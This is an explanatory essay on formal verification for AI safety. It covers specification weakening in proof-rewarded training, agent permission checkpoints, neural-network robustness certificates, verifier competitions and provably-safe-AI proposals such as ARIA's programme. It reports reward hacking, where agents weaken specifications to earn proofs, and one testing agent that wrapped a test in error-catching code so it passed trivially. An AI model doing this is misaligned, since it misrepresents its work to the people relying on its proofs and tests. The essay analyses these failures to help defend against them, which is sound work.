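Developers train many AI systems by rewarding success, and in program verification the easiest success to measure is an accepted proof. When a program violates its specification, an agent can't prove that specification, but it can still earn the reward by weakening the specification and proving the weaker version. If training rewards proofs of original and weakened specifications equally, every reward for a faulty program teaches the agent to weaken specifications.

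For example, suppose 70% of programs meet their original specifications, and an agent can prove 60% of those. If the agent cannot change the specification, it completes proofs for 42% of all programs, and all of these are correct. Now suppose the agent weakens the specification in half the cases where it gets stuck, and always finds a proof after doing so. It then completes proofs for 71% of programs, but only 79% of those meet their original specifications. If it weakens the specification every time it gets stuck, every program gets a proof, so a proof leaves the probability that a program meets its original specification at 70%.

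The rate of accepted proofs rises at each step, from 42% to 71% to 100%, while each proof becomes less informative. Anyone who judges an agent by how many proofs it finishes will therefore prefer the version whose proofs are least informative.

Tolmach and Klaus list several ways a statement can be weak, which a queue shared by several tasks can illustrate. The specification might require only that any items that come out do so in the order they went in. A queue that loses every item satisfies this. The specification might also be vacuous, applying only when the queue has fewer than zero items. Or the model might let only one task run at a time, so that the theorem holds because the model excludes the simultaneous access that causes trouble.

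An agent can produce an empty check even when it isn't rewarded for finished proofs. In one run, the testing agent built by Maaz and colleagues wrote a test that passed because the agent had wrapped the whole test in code that caught any failure. The agent had been instructed to consider whether a passing test was trivial, and when it did, it found and removed the wrapper. The test then failed and exposed a real bug.

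### Who should write the specification?

The person who approves a specification should know what the program is for and have nothing to gain from the proof succeeding. An agent can draft the specification, but the agent that has to find the proof should not approve it. Knowing the program's purpose matters because a proof cannot settle what the program is supposed to do. For example, Maaz and colleagues reported that the Easter function in Python's date library returned dates that were not Sundays when set to the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ.

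Approving formal statements takes a lot of work. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the company Succinct, reports that when Succinct used Claude to formalize a cryptographic paper, most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which needed careful review over dozens of rounds. A full protocol can require someone to read a thousand lines of Lean. The team still found this review much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand, and the review went faster when Claude put the English statements beside the Lean code.

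People used to do much more of the proving. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps on its own but still needed him as a "project manager" for the whole formalization. Agents now manage far larger projects, so human attention is probably best spent on the statements being proved.

Andrews and Zhang give much of the reviewing to a second agent. That should catch many careless mistakes, but two copies of the same model may misinterpret a function in the same way, and AI judges have missed about a quarter of faulty specifications in tests. Andrews and Zhang's comparison with real Python protects better, because CPython's behaviour doesn't depend on either agent's interpretation. A program with no older version to compare it with lacks this protection, so a person needs to check its specification more closely.

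Developers can also reduce the incentive itself. They can settle the specification before the proof starts and require a person to approve each later change after comparing the old and new versions. They can reward a counterexample as much as a proof, as long as running the program confirms it. An agent working on a faulty program could then earn its reward by finding the fault.

Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but says that calling a system "formally verified" does not fill him with confidence, partly because the phrase has so many different meanings. A customer can learn more by asking who wrote the specification and whether it changed after the proof began.

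### Limits on what an agent may do

These proofs are all about programs, but verification can also be used to prove a limit on an agent's actions, whatever code or text the agent produces. The usual method is to place a checkpoint between the agent and its tools and write rules for which requests it lets through. Amazon does this in AgentCore, its service for running agents. The rules are written in Cedar, the language whose validator Amazon's engineers modelled in Lean.

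Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, and one rule permits a refund of up to £100 if the order belongs to the customer asking. The shop wants to know that the agent can never refund more than £100. Each rule is a logical condition on the request, so a solver can search for a permitted request for more than £100. If it proves that there is none, the limit holds for every request. If a colleague later adds a rule that lets agents acting for managers refund any amount, the solver will find a counterexample, such as a £500 refund on a manager's behalf.

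This proof doesn't require anyone to understand the agent. It would hold even if an attacker had tricked the agent into trying to empty the account. But it assumes that every refund passes through the checkpoint. If the agent also has a password for the payment system, the theorem about the rules remains true, but the agent can bypass them by issuing refunds directly.

The statement can also be too weak. An agent that issues 60 refunds of £90 to the same customer has given away £5,400 without breaking the rule. To prevent that, the checkpoint has to keep a running total, and the theorem has to cover that total as well as each refund. Rules like these are short enough for the shop's owner to read and approve, which is much harder with a thousand lines of Lean. But they suit only harms that people can describe in terms of individual requests and a few recorded facts. For example, a simple rule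 about amounts can't ensure that the agent gives refunds to the customers who deserve them.

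## Robustness certificates and accuracy proofs for neural networks

A checkpoint can limit what an AI agent does without any proof about the neural network that controls it. But some claims are about the network itself, such as that a car's camera software will never mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Nobody can fully specify this, because nobody has precisely defined what a stop sign looks like from every angle and in all weather. Researchers have mostly worked on a narrower property that they can define exactly.

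An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into classes. Researchers discovered in 2013 that a change too small for people to notice can make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer, for example by labelling a panda as a gibbon. They call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define a classifier F as locally robust at an input x if every input x′ within a distance ε of x gets the same label:

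‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x)

A robustness certificate is a proof that a network is locally robust at one particular input. Distance from that input can mean the largest change to any single colour value, or the straight-line distance, which combines all the changes.

A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker may change each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. One photograph can have up to 17³⁰⁷² such versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits, so nobody can try them all.

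### Bounding the outputs layer by layer

The simplest way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each input can take, computes the range of each unit in the next layer, and continues until it has a range for every output. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains this method and builds on it.

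Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. A small network gives it two scores:

cat = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

dog = 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. The cat score is 1.0 and the dog score is 0.4, so the label is "cat". If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. The cat score is then at least 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.9, and the dog score is at most 2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.6. The label is therefore "cat" for every permitted picture, and this proof is a certificate. The table shows the same calculation for larger limits.

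| Limit ε | Lowest cat score | Highest dog score | Result | Cat's true smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Certificate | 0.40 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.84 | No verdict | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 | No verdict | −0.20 |

At 0.11 the method fails to prove the network robust, although it is. The lowest cat score requires a dark first pixel and the highest dog score requires a bright one, so no picture can have both. Intervals don't record such dependencies, and in a deep network the resulting error builds up from layer to layer.

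A verifier can recover the lost information by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If x₁ is at most 0.6, the cat score is still at least 0.78, but the dog score is at most 0.62. If x₁ is at least 0.6, the cat score is at least 0.89 and the dog score is at most 0.84. Cat wins in both cases, so the network is robust at 0.11. At 0.20, splitting cannot prove robustness, because pixels of 0.8 and 0.2 give a cat score of 1.0 and a dog score of 1.2.

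A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has a proof or a counterexample, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Leading verifiers use tighter bounds than plain intervals and run many cases at once on graphics processors, yet they still fail on many networks. In adversarial training, developers attack a network during training so that it learns to resist attacks. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that leading verifiers can't certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time.

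Developers who want certificates therefore train the network to be easy to certify by penalizing it when its bounds overlap. Oddly, crude intervals work better for this than tighter bounds, apparently because they make the training problem smoother. The best current methods mix this penalty with adversarial training. Methods by De Palma and by Melis and colleagues also have the network learn from a "teacher", a second network trained against attacks.

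### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing works with almost any network. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random noise to many copies of the picture and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the smoothed classifier keeps its label within a straight-line distance of

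R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Moving the picture by a distance d shifts its noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by the same amount, so the two labels tie when d reaches R.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16, the largest that can be certified from these two probabilities alone. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph can change each value by about 5/255 within this radius.

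These certificates have a small chance of being wrong because they rely on an estimate of pA from a sample. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take over four million copies. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the pictures harder to recognize. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so deploying the original classifier provides no guarantee.

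### Between the best attack and the certificates

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly however an attacker changes them within a set limit. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on it, since an image that survives every known attack may still have an undiscovered adversarial example. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as a ceiling on what complete verification could certify. Certificates give a lower bound, and the true value may be anywhere between the two.

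*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to certify. A leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The upper bound in the table counts an image as robust if the verifier ran out of time on it.

| Network | Limit | Accuracy without attacks | Certified | Ran out of time | Robust accuracy lies between |
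|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% and 72.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% and 74.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% and 36.8% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% and 35.9% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the verifier certifies fewer inputs for the wide network than for the standard one, but the wide network may still be more robust. At 8/255, the verifier has proved or disproved robustness for nearly every input.

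Adversarially trained networks look much better at the same limit. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust CIFAR-10 models get between 27% and 64% right at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and between 82% and 94% without any attack. Verifiers can't certify most of these models' answers, so the 64% figure is largely unproven. Even so, someone who wants the highest robust accuracy should probably choose the network that scored 64%. The certified network is better only if AutoAttack missed an adversarial example for at least 27 of every 100 test pictures.

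Attack results deserve some suspicion. *RobustBench*, which ranks robust models, notes that almost all of the defences in a large study were weaker under AutoAttack than originally reported. A certificate avoids this problem because no later attack within the certified limit can invalidate it.

Certificates that surprised anyone are harder to find. For the standard network at 8/255, the verifier certified 96% of the pictures for which it found no counterexample. To someone who already knew that it had found none, a certificate therefore carried 0.05 bits of information. For the wide network at 2/255, the figures are 81% and 0.3 bits. Certificates would be most informative for adversarially trained networks, but verifiers can't handle those. Most of the surprises on record are counterexamples, including some inside regions that a verifier had certified.

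### The 2026 verifier competition

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe took place in July 2026. Thirteen tools tried to prove or refute thousands of statements about networks, each within a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the table shows seven of the tools.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
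|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | none reported |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | none reported |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months by having Claude Code write it, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Agate's developer blames its result on a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

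SuperSimple's results give some idea of how hard the problems were. It attacks the network, computes bounds without splitting into cases, and stops if neither step solves the problem. It solved 46% of the problems. Many of the results would therefore not have surprised an expert.

The last column probably understates the number of false proofs. The organizers generally don't know the right answers, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two sets of problems address this weakness. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks, and SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known answers.

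A low error count is weak evidence that a tool proves its answers, because a good search for violations can produce similar results. SobolBox reports that a property holds when it has searched for violations and found none, and its developer says these answers are unsound. It still received credit for 204 of them and made only two recorded errors.

Most of these tools are large programs, and no proof assistant's kernel checks their results. The organizers want to eventually require a separate proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Errors in the verifiers would then matter much less, just as errors in proof-search programs matter less when Lean's kernel checks the proofs they find.

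### When rounding breaks a certificate

Many verifiers treat a network's computations as exact real arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted the verdicts of a complete verifier. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unmodified test image.

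*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified certifier. The certifier uses a bound, L, on how fast the winning score's lead can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is greater than L × ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the label. The certifier does its own arithmetic exactly, and L is usually larger than necessary, which leaves a spare margin that might absorb rounding errors in the network.

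For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. A search of the test pictures at the standard limits found none. But someone who controls the network's weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, then cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In the usual 32-bit format, however, 1,000,000.30 becomes 1,000,000.3125, so subtracting the million leaves 0.3125 instead of 0.30, and many such errors together can change a label.

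The altered network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures. Murray found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates at the standard limit. Similar changes to networks that classify clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs produced 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively. The 370 made up 7.9% of all certificates for the CIFAR-10 network.

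Rounding is probably a minor concern for a company that trained its own network in the ordinary way. It matters much more to someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a certificate to trust it. Murray also gives a method that accounts for rounding, with a proof in Rocq. In tests, it rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and took milliseconds per picture. However, Murray ran those tests on a separate Python version that nobody has verified.

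Rounding also affects how the competition judges counterexamples. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample whose input was slightly outside the permitted range, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules required the input to be within the range, with no tolerance. They still allowed an error of 0.0001 in the outputs, but a counterexample that needed this allowance could not be used to penalize another tool's proof.

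### Do small changes matter?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows only that the classifier gives the same label to all pictures close to the original. That label may be wrong, and the original may already be an adversarial example. A useless classifier that gives every picture the same label gets a certificate for every picture.

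The usual limits don't cover attackers who rotate or shift a picture, plant hidden triggers during training, or steal the model. Certificates can also help an attacker, because they reveal where adversarial examples can't be. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that uses this information. It found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its typical change was over 10% smaller.

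Some certified changes are extremely small. One set of problems in the competition concerns a robot that has to recognize objects as its camera moves, and the examples are a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A certificate for changes that small gives very little information about how well the robot will recognize objects as it crosses a room.

Mangal and colleagues defend small limits on pixel changes as a minimum requirement. They argue that nobody can formally define which pictures look alike to people, whereas a distance is precise enough for a proof. Researchers have adapted these methods to rotations by limiting the angle instead of the pixel changes. A network that a tiny change can fool has probably learned to rely on the wrong features, which is worth knowing even if nobody attacks the network.

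Their best reply to the charge that certificates can't detect an attack is that a system can check each picture as it arrives, accept the label only if it can certify that label at limit ε, and send every other picture to a person. If an attacker has altered an accepted picture by no more than ε, the original must have had the same label, so the attack did not change the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee for attackers who stay within the limit, so the dispute is mainly about whether real attackers do.

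Many attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Mangal and colleagues themselves cite printed glasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign. Such attacks can change part of a picture a great deal, so a certificate that covers changes of up to 8/255 per pixel offers no protection against them. But an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a system that faces such an attacker needs local robustness to be secure, though it may need more than that. The lack of a certificate can therefore be a serious warning, as defenders argue, even though critics are right that having one is weak evidence of security.

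Certificates for language have a similar gap. In another set of problems in the competition, the task is to verify that a small network recognizes when someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. The designers generated rewordings of each question, turned each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around them. A certificate covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it. The network also only classifies the question, so the certificate doesn't cover the chatbot's reply.

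### A shorter proof of a known accuracy

Local robustness concerns one input at a time. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements about a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs, few enough for a computer to run a model on all of them and measure its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

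After that, no proof could add information about the accuracy. Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding a model allows a shorter proof. They used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights how it computes its answers.

The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copy whichever gets the most. If the numbers are 10, 20, 30 and 50, nearly all the attention goes to 50. If they are 49, 49, 49 and 50, only about 53% does, so mistakes are more likely when several numbers are close to the largest.

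The shorter proofs rely on this description to avoid checking every input. For instance, the order of the numbers barely affects the models' outputs, so a proof can assume the worst order for each set of numbers instead of trying every order. A proof can also show that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must be right on related inputs with four. The table compares three of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

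| Proof | Computing steps | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use all of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computing than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. If the explanation had been badly wrong, the proof would have guaranteed much less. The guarantee can therefore be used to grade the explanation, which is more objective than asking whether it sounds convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method and cites two later studies that use it. But Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs did not lead to "qualitatively novel insights", since they had already worked out how the models operate.

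With more numbers, checking every input soon becomes impossible, and a short proof could then establish something new. Even then, a random sample of 100,000 inputs is enough to estimate an accuracy near 99.9% to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and a guarantee of 95% adds little to that. A proof would be more useful if it could rule out failures too rare for a sample to find, but these guarantees are much too loose to do that. The middle proof allows failures on 4.7% of inputs, nearly 60 times the true rate.

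The main obstacle is that small errors add up. A short proof replaces part of the network with a simpler approximation, and its error bound has to cover the case where all the resulting errors push in the worst direction. If a hundred independent errors are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum is typically around 10, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for 100. In one of these models, approximating several matrices separately gave an error bound so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

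### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is often hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nearly everyone believes it because nobody has found a reason for zeros to be more or less common. Similarly, a proof about a network has to rule out every way in which its parts could combine to cause a failure, even if nothing suggests that they do.

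ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, in which a model's parts are assumed to be unrelated until someone points out a connection. They give a best estimate that new discoveries can change. For the models that find the largest number, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

An explanation that anyone can revise needs a standard of quality. ARC suggests adding two amounts of surprise, both measured in bits. One is the surprise in the explanation itself, which counts the coincidences it includes without explaining. The other is how surprising the behaviour remains once you accept the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

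ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The goal is to explain why it outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
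| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, unexplained. Specifying the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits, one for each of 15 pairs of connections. This pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" to about 78% and saves barely more than those 15 bits.

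The last step accounts for everything by using 7 more bits to note that each AND gate in the top half matches an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. Since "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. The last gate outputs true if either half is true, so it always outputs true.

This explanation is also a proof, and it is much shorter than checking 256 cases. The two before it are not proofs, but the totals let us compare all four. As with the compact proofs, we knew from the start that the circuit always outputs "true". The bits here therefore measure how well we understand that fact, unlike the bits in a check's result, which measure what we learn about whether a statement is true.

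The totals depend partly on what someone counts as a coincidence. This is easy to decide for this circuit, because its designer chose each gate at random and knew there was nothing else to find. In a trained network, nobody knows what patterns remain, so a low total doesn't show that they have all been found.

ARC's pessimism about proofs also applies mainly to networks trained without proofs in mind. Training a network to be easy to certify avoids part of the problem, and Murray reports that people have recently applied certificates based on L to models with billions of parameters. Those certificates cover only small changes to an input, so they don't provide the broader assurance ARC wants, that a network won't behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. The CIFAR-10 figures also show how much accuracy a network can lose when trained this way.

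The most serious objection to estimates is that they can miss deliberate deception. Assuming that parts are unrelated is reasonable for the digits of π, which nobody designed, but someone who plants a hidden trigger in a network creates a connection and tries to keep others from finding it. An estimate that missed the connection would be wrong with high confidence, whereas a valid proof that covered the trigger could not be wrong. ARC expects to have to build its explanation of the network during training, so that the explanation can account for how any such trigger got there. Its worked examples so far are a circuit with eight inputs and a transformer that compares four numbers, and neither contains a deliberately hidden trigger.

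## Proposals to prove that AI systems are safe

Nobody can prove that a large neural network has good intentions, or even state precisely what that would mean. Some researchers therefore want proofs that an AI system's actions are safe, whatever goes on inside the network.

### The two main proposals

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the boldest proposal. They want developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts at any task, so that it provably meets requirements set by people. They say this is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI.

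They start from the claim that an AI's computations endanger us only when they lead to harmful actions. They also believe that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions to forbid. People could then require even an AI that nobody understands to prove that each action it recommends is safe. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the AI could find the proof without anyone having to trust it. Their examples include DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

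*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose lead author is David Dalrymple, defines the approach more exactly. A guaranteed safe system has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. One form of guarantee is a limit ε on the probability of harm:

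P(the system violates the specification | the world model) ≤ ε

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything else. Where possible, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

Suppose an AI system controls the outlet of a tank that holds 100 units of rainwater. In the world model, rain adds at most 5 units an hour and a fully open outlet removes 8. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Once an hour, a simple program checks the level. If it is above 90, the program opens the outlet fully until the next reading. Otherwise, the AI may control the outlet freely until then.

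If the level is at 90 or below, it can reach at most 95 before the next reading. If it is above 90, it falls by at least 3 units an hour. A tank that starts at 95 or below therefore never goes above 95. This proof works for any AI, including one that is trying to cause a flood. But a storm that adds 15 units an hour can still overflow the tank, and the theorem remains true. The theorem also remains true if the tank empties into a neighbour's cellar, because the specification doesn't mention the cellar.

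### Where the doubt lies

Suppose the intended claim is true exactly when the world model is faithful, the specification is faithful, and the system meets the specification in the model. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the claim has a probability of about 0.38. The table shows how much learning that each condition holds would raise that probability.

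| What someone establishes | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|
| The system meets the specification (the proof) | 0.42 |
| The specification is faithful | 0.54 |
| The world model is faithful | 0.63 |

Here the proof is the least useful of the three. By contrast, for a program that only has to keep other programs out of its memory, the probability of being correct might be 0.97 for the model, 0.95 for the specification and 0.3 for the code. A proof would raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.28 to 0.92. So the value of a safety proof depends heavily on how much of the outside world the model has to describe.

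A good record of predictions is not enough to show that a world model is faithful. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that errors in a model's observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions even if the model is usually accurate. For example, the model of the tank could be right on thousands of ordinary days but wrong during a storm, when safety depends on its predictions.

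*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that people can analyse formally, and points to methods for measuring how far a simplified model departs from the original. That would help, but small errors add up. If a model has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong each hour, its chance of going wrong within a day is at most about 0.24%. Over a year, the chance could be as high as 58%, so a guarantee that ignored this would be almost worthless.

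### What the UK programme built and dropped

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under the original plan, some teams would develop languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organization would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would try the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine of these teams had funding by April 2025. ARIA hoped the programme would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a proof.

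ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the skills needed anyway. ARIA then dropped the second phase of the trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had wrongly assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

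Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the software tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The programme has produced some world models. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a more basic goal for the theory teams, which is to define, in a single dissertation-length document, the languages that people and AI systems would use to write models, specifications and proofs.

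ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, which invites further proposals, says a separate team will attack each verified system. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the call offered £2 million to £3 million for the attackers and £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team of builders. Offering attackers nearly as much as each team of builders is a good sign, because attackers can find faults that the formal statement leaves out. Systems built on verified components such as seL4, including a helicopter that carries people, withstood sustained attacks in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme.

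ARIA attributes the changes to the pace of AI progress, so they don't show that the original plan would have failed. But the programme has moved towards software, where a world model is easiest to get right and proofs are therefore more likely to be informative. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and assumptions will become the main things people have to trust. Several of ARIA's tools are meant to help people examine them, for instance by searching for odd cases or by raising an alarm when observations stop matching the model. In the tank example, such an alarm could go off as soon as more than 5 units of rain fell in an hour.

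### Dickson's five limits

Andrew Dickson argues that neither proposal will soon provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. He first objects that proofs are about symbols, so any guarantee about the physical world covers only a rough approximation of it over a short period. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson cites estimates that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

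His second and third objections are that the worst threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect enough data to run the models. He thinks we would need to simulate whole human bodies for years to predict how a new virus would affect people. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

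Dickson's fourth objection is that AI will help with proofs much more than with models, at least until it is so powerful that the help comes too late. He was right about proofs. Keles writes that AI has made formal verification mainstream and that people now ask what they still can't prove. Dickson's prediction about models looks much less certain, because AI systems capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis may well speed up biology too, though they will still need measurements that take time to collect.

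The last objection is that a customer can check a proof that a certain DNA synthesizer is safe, but she can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her matches the one in the proof. She has even less evidence about a chatbot on a distant server. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open questions. Proof alone probably can't solve it, since somebody has to inspect the machine or trust whoever made it.

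The objection about simulation is weaker than it looks, because a proof can set limits on a system without predicting its every move. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a frictionless spring. If the spring has stiffness k and the total energy is E, the weight can never move farther from its resting point than

√(2E/k)

This limit holds forever, and nobody has to simulate the spring's swings to know that. The rule for the water tank works the same way. But these limits exist because the spring and the tank are simple, and nobody has found a comparable rule for what a virus does to a person.

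### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that he likes formal verification but that many papers claim too much for it. He thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. He also thinks a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

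Moving the doubt can be useful, even though he is right that a proof doesn't eliminate it. Nobody knows how to answer "Will this AI ever flood the building?", but a hydrologist can use records to answer "Can more than 5 units of rain fall in an hour?", and anyone who doubts the answer can check the same records. A proof that reduces the first question to the second is worth having even if some doubt about rain remains.

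In other cases, the new question is harder than the old one. Hatfield-Dodds reads Tegmark and Omohundro as asking synthesis machines to prove that DNA is safe for humans, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". But their example of a machine that can't make certain pathogens is much narrower. His criticism is fair when applied to the broader guarantee proposed in the 2024 paper, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit.

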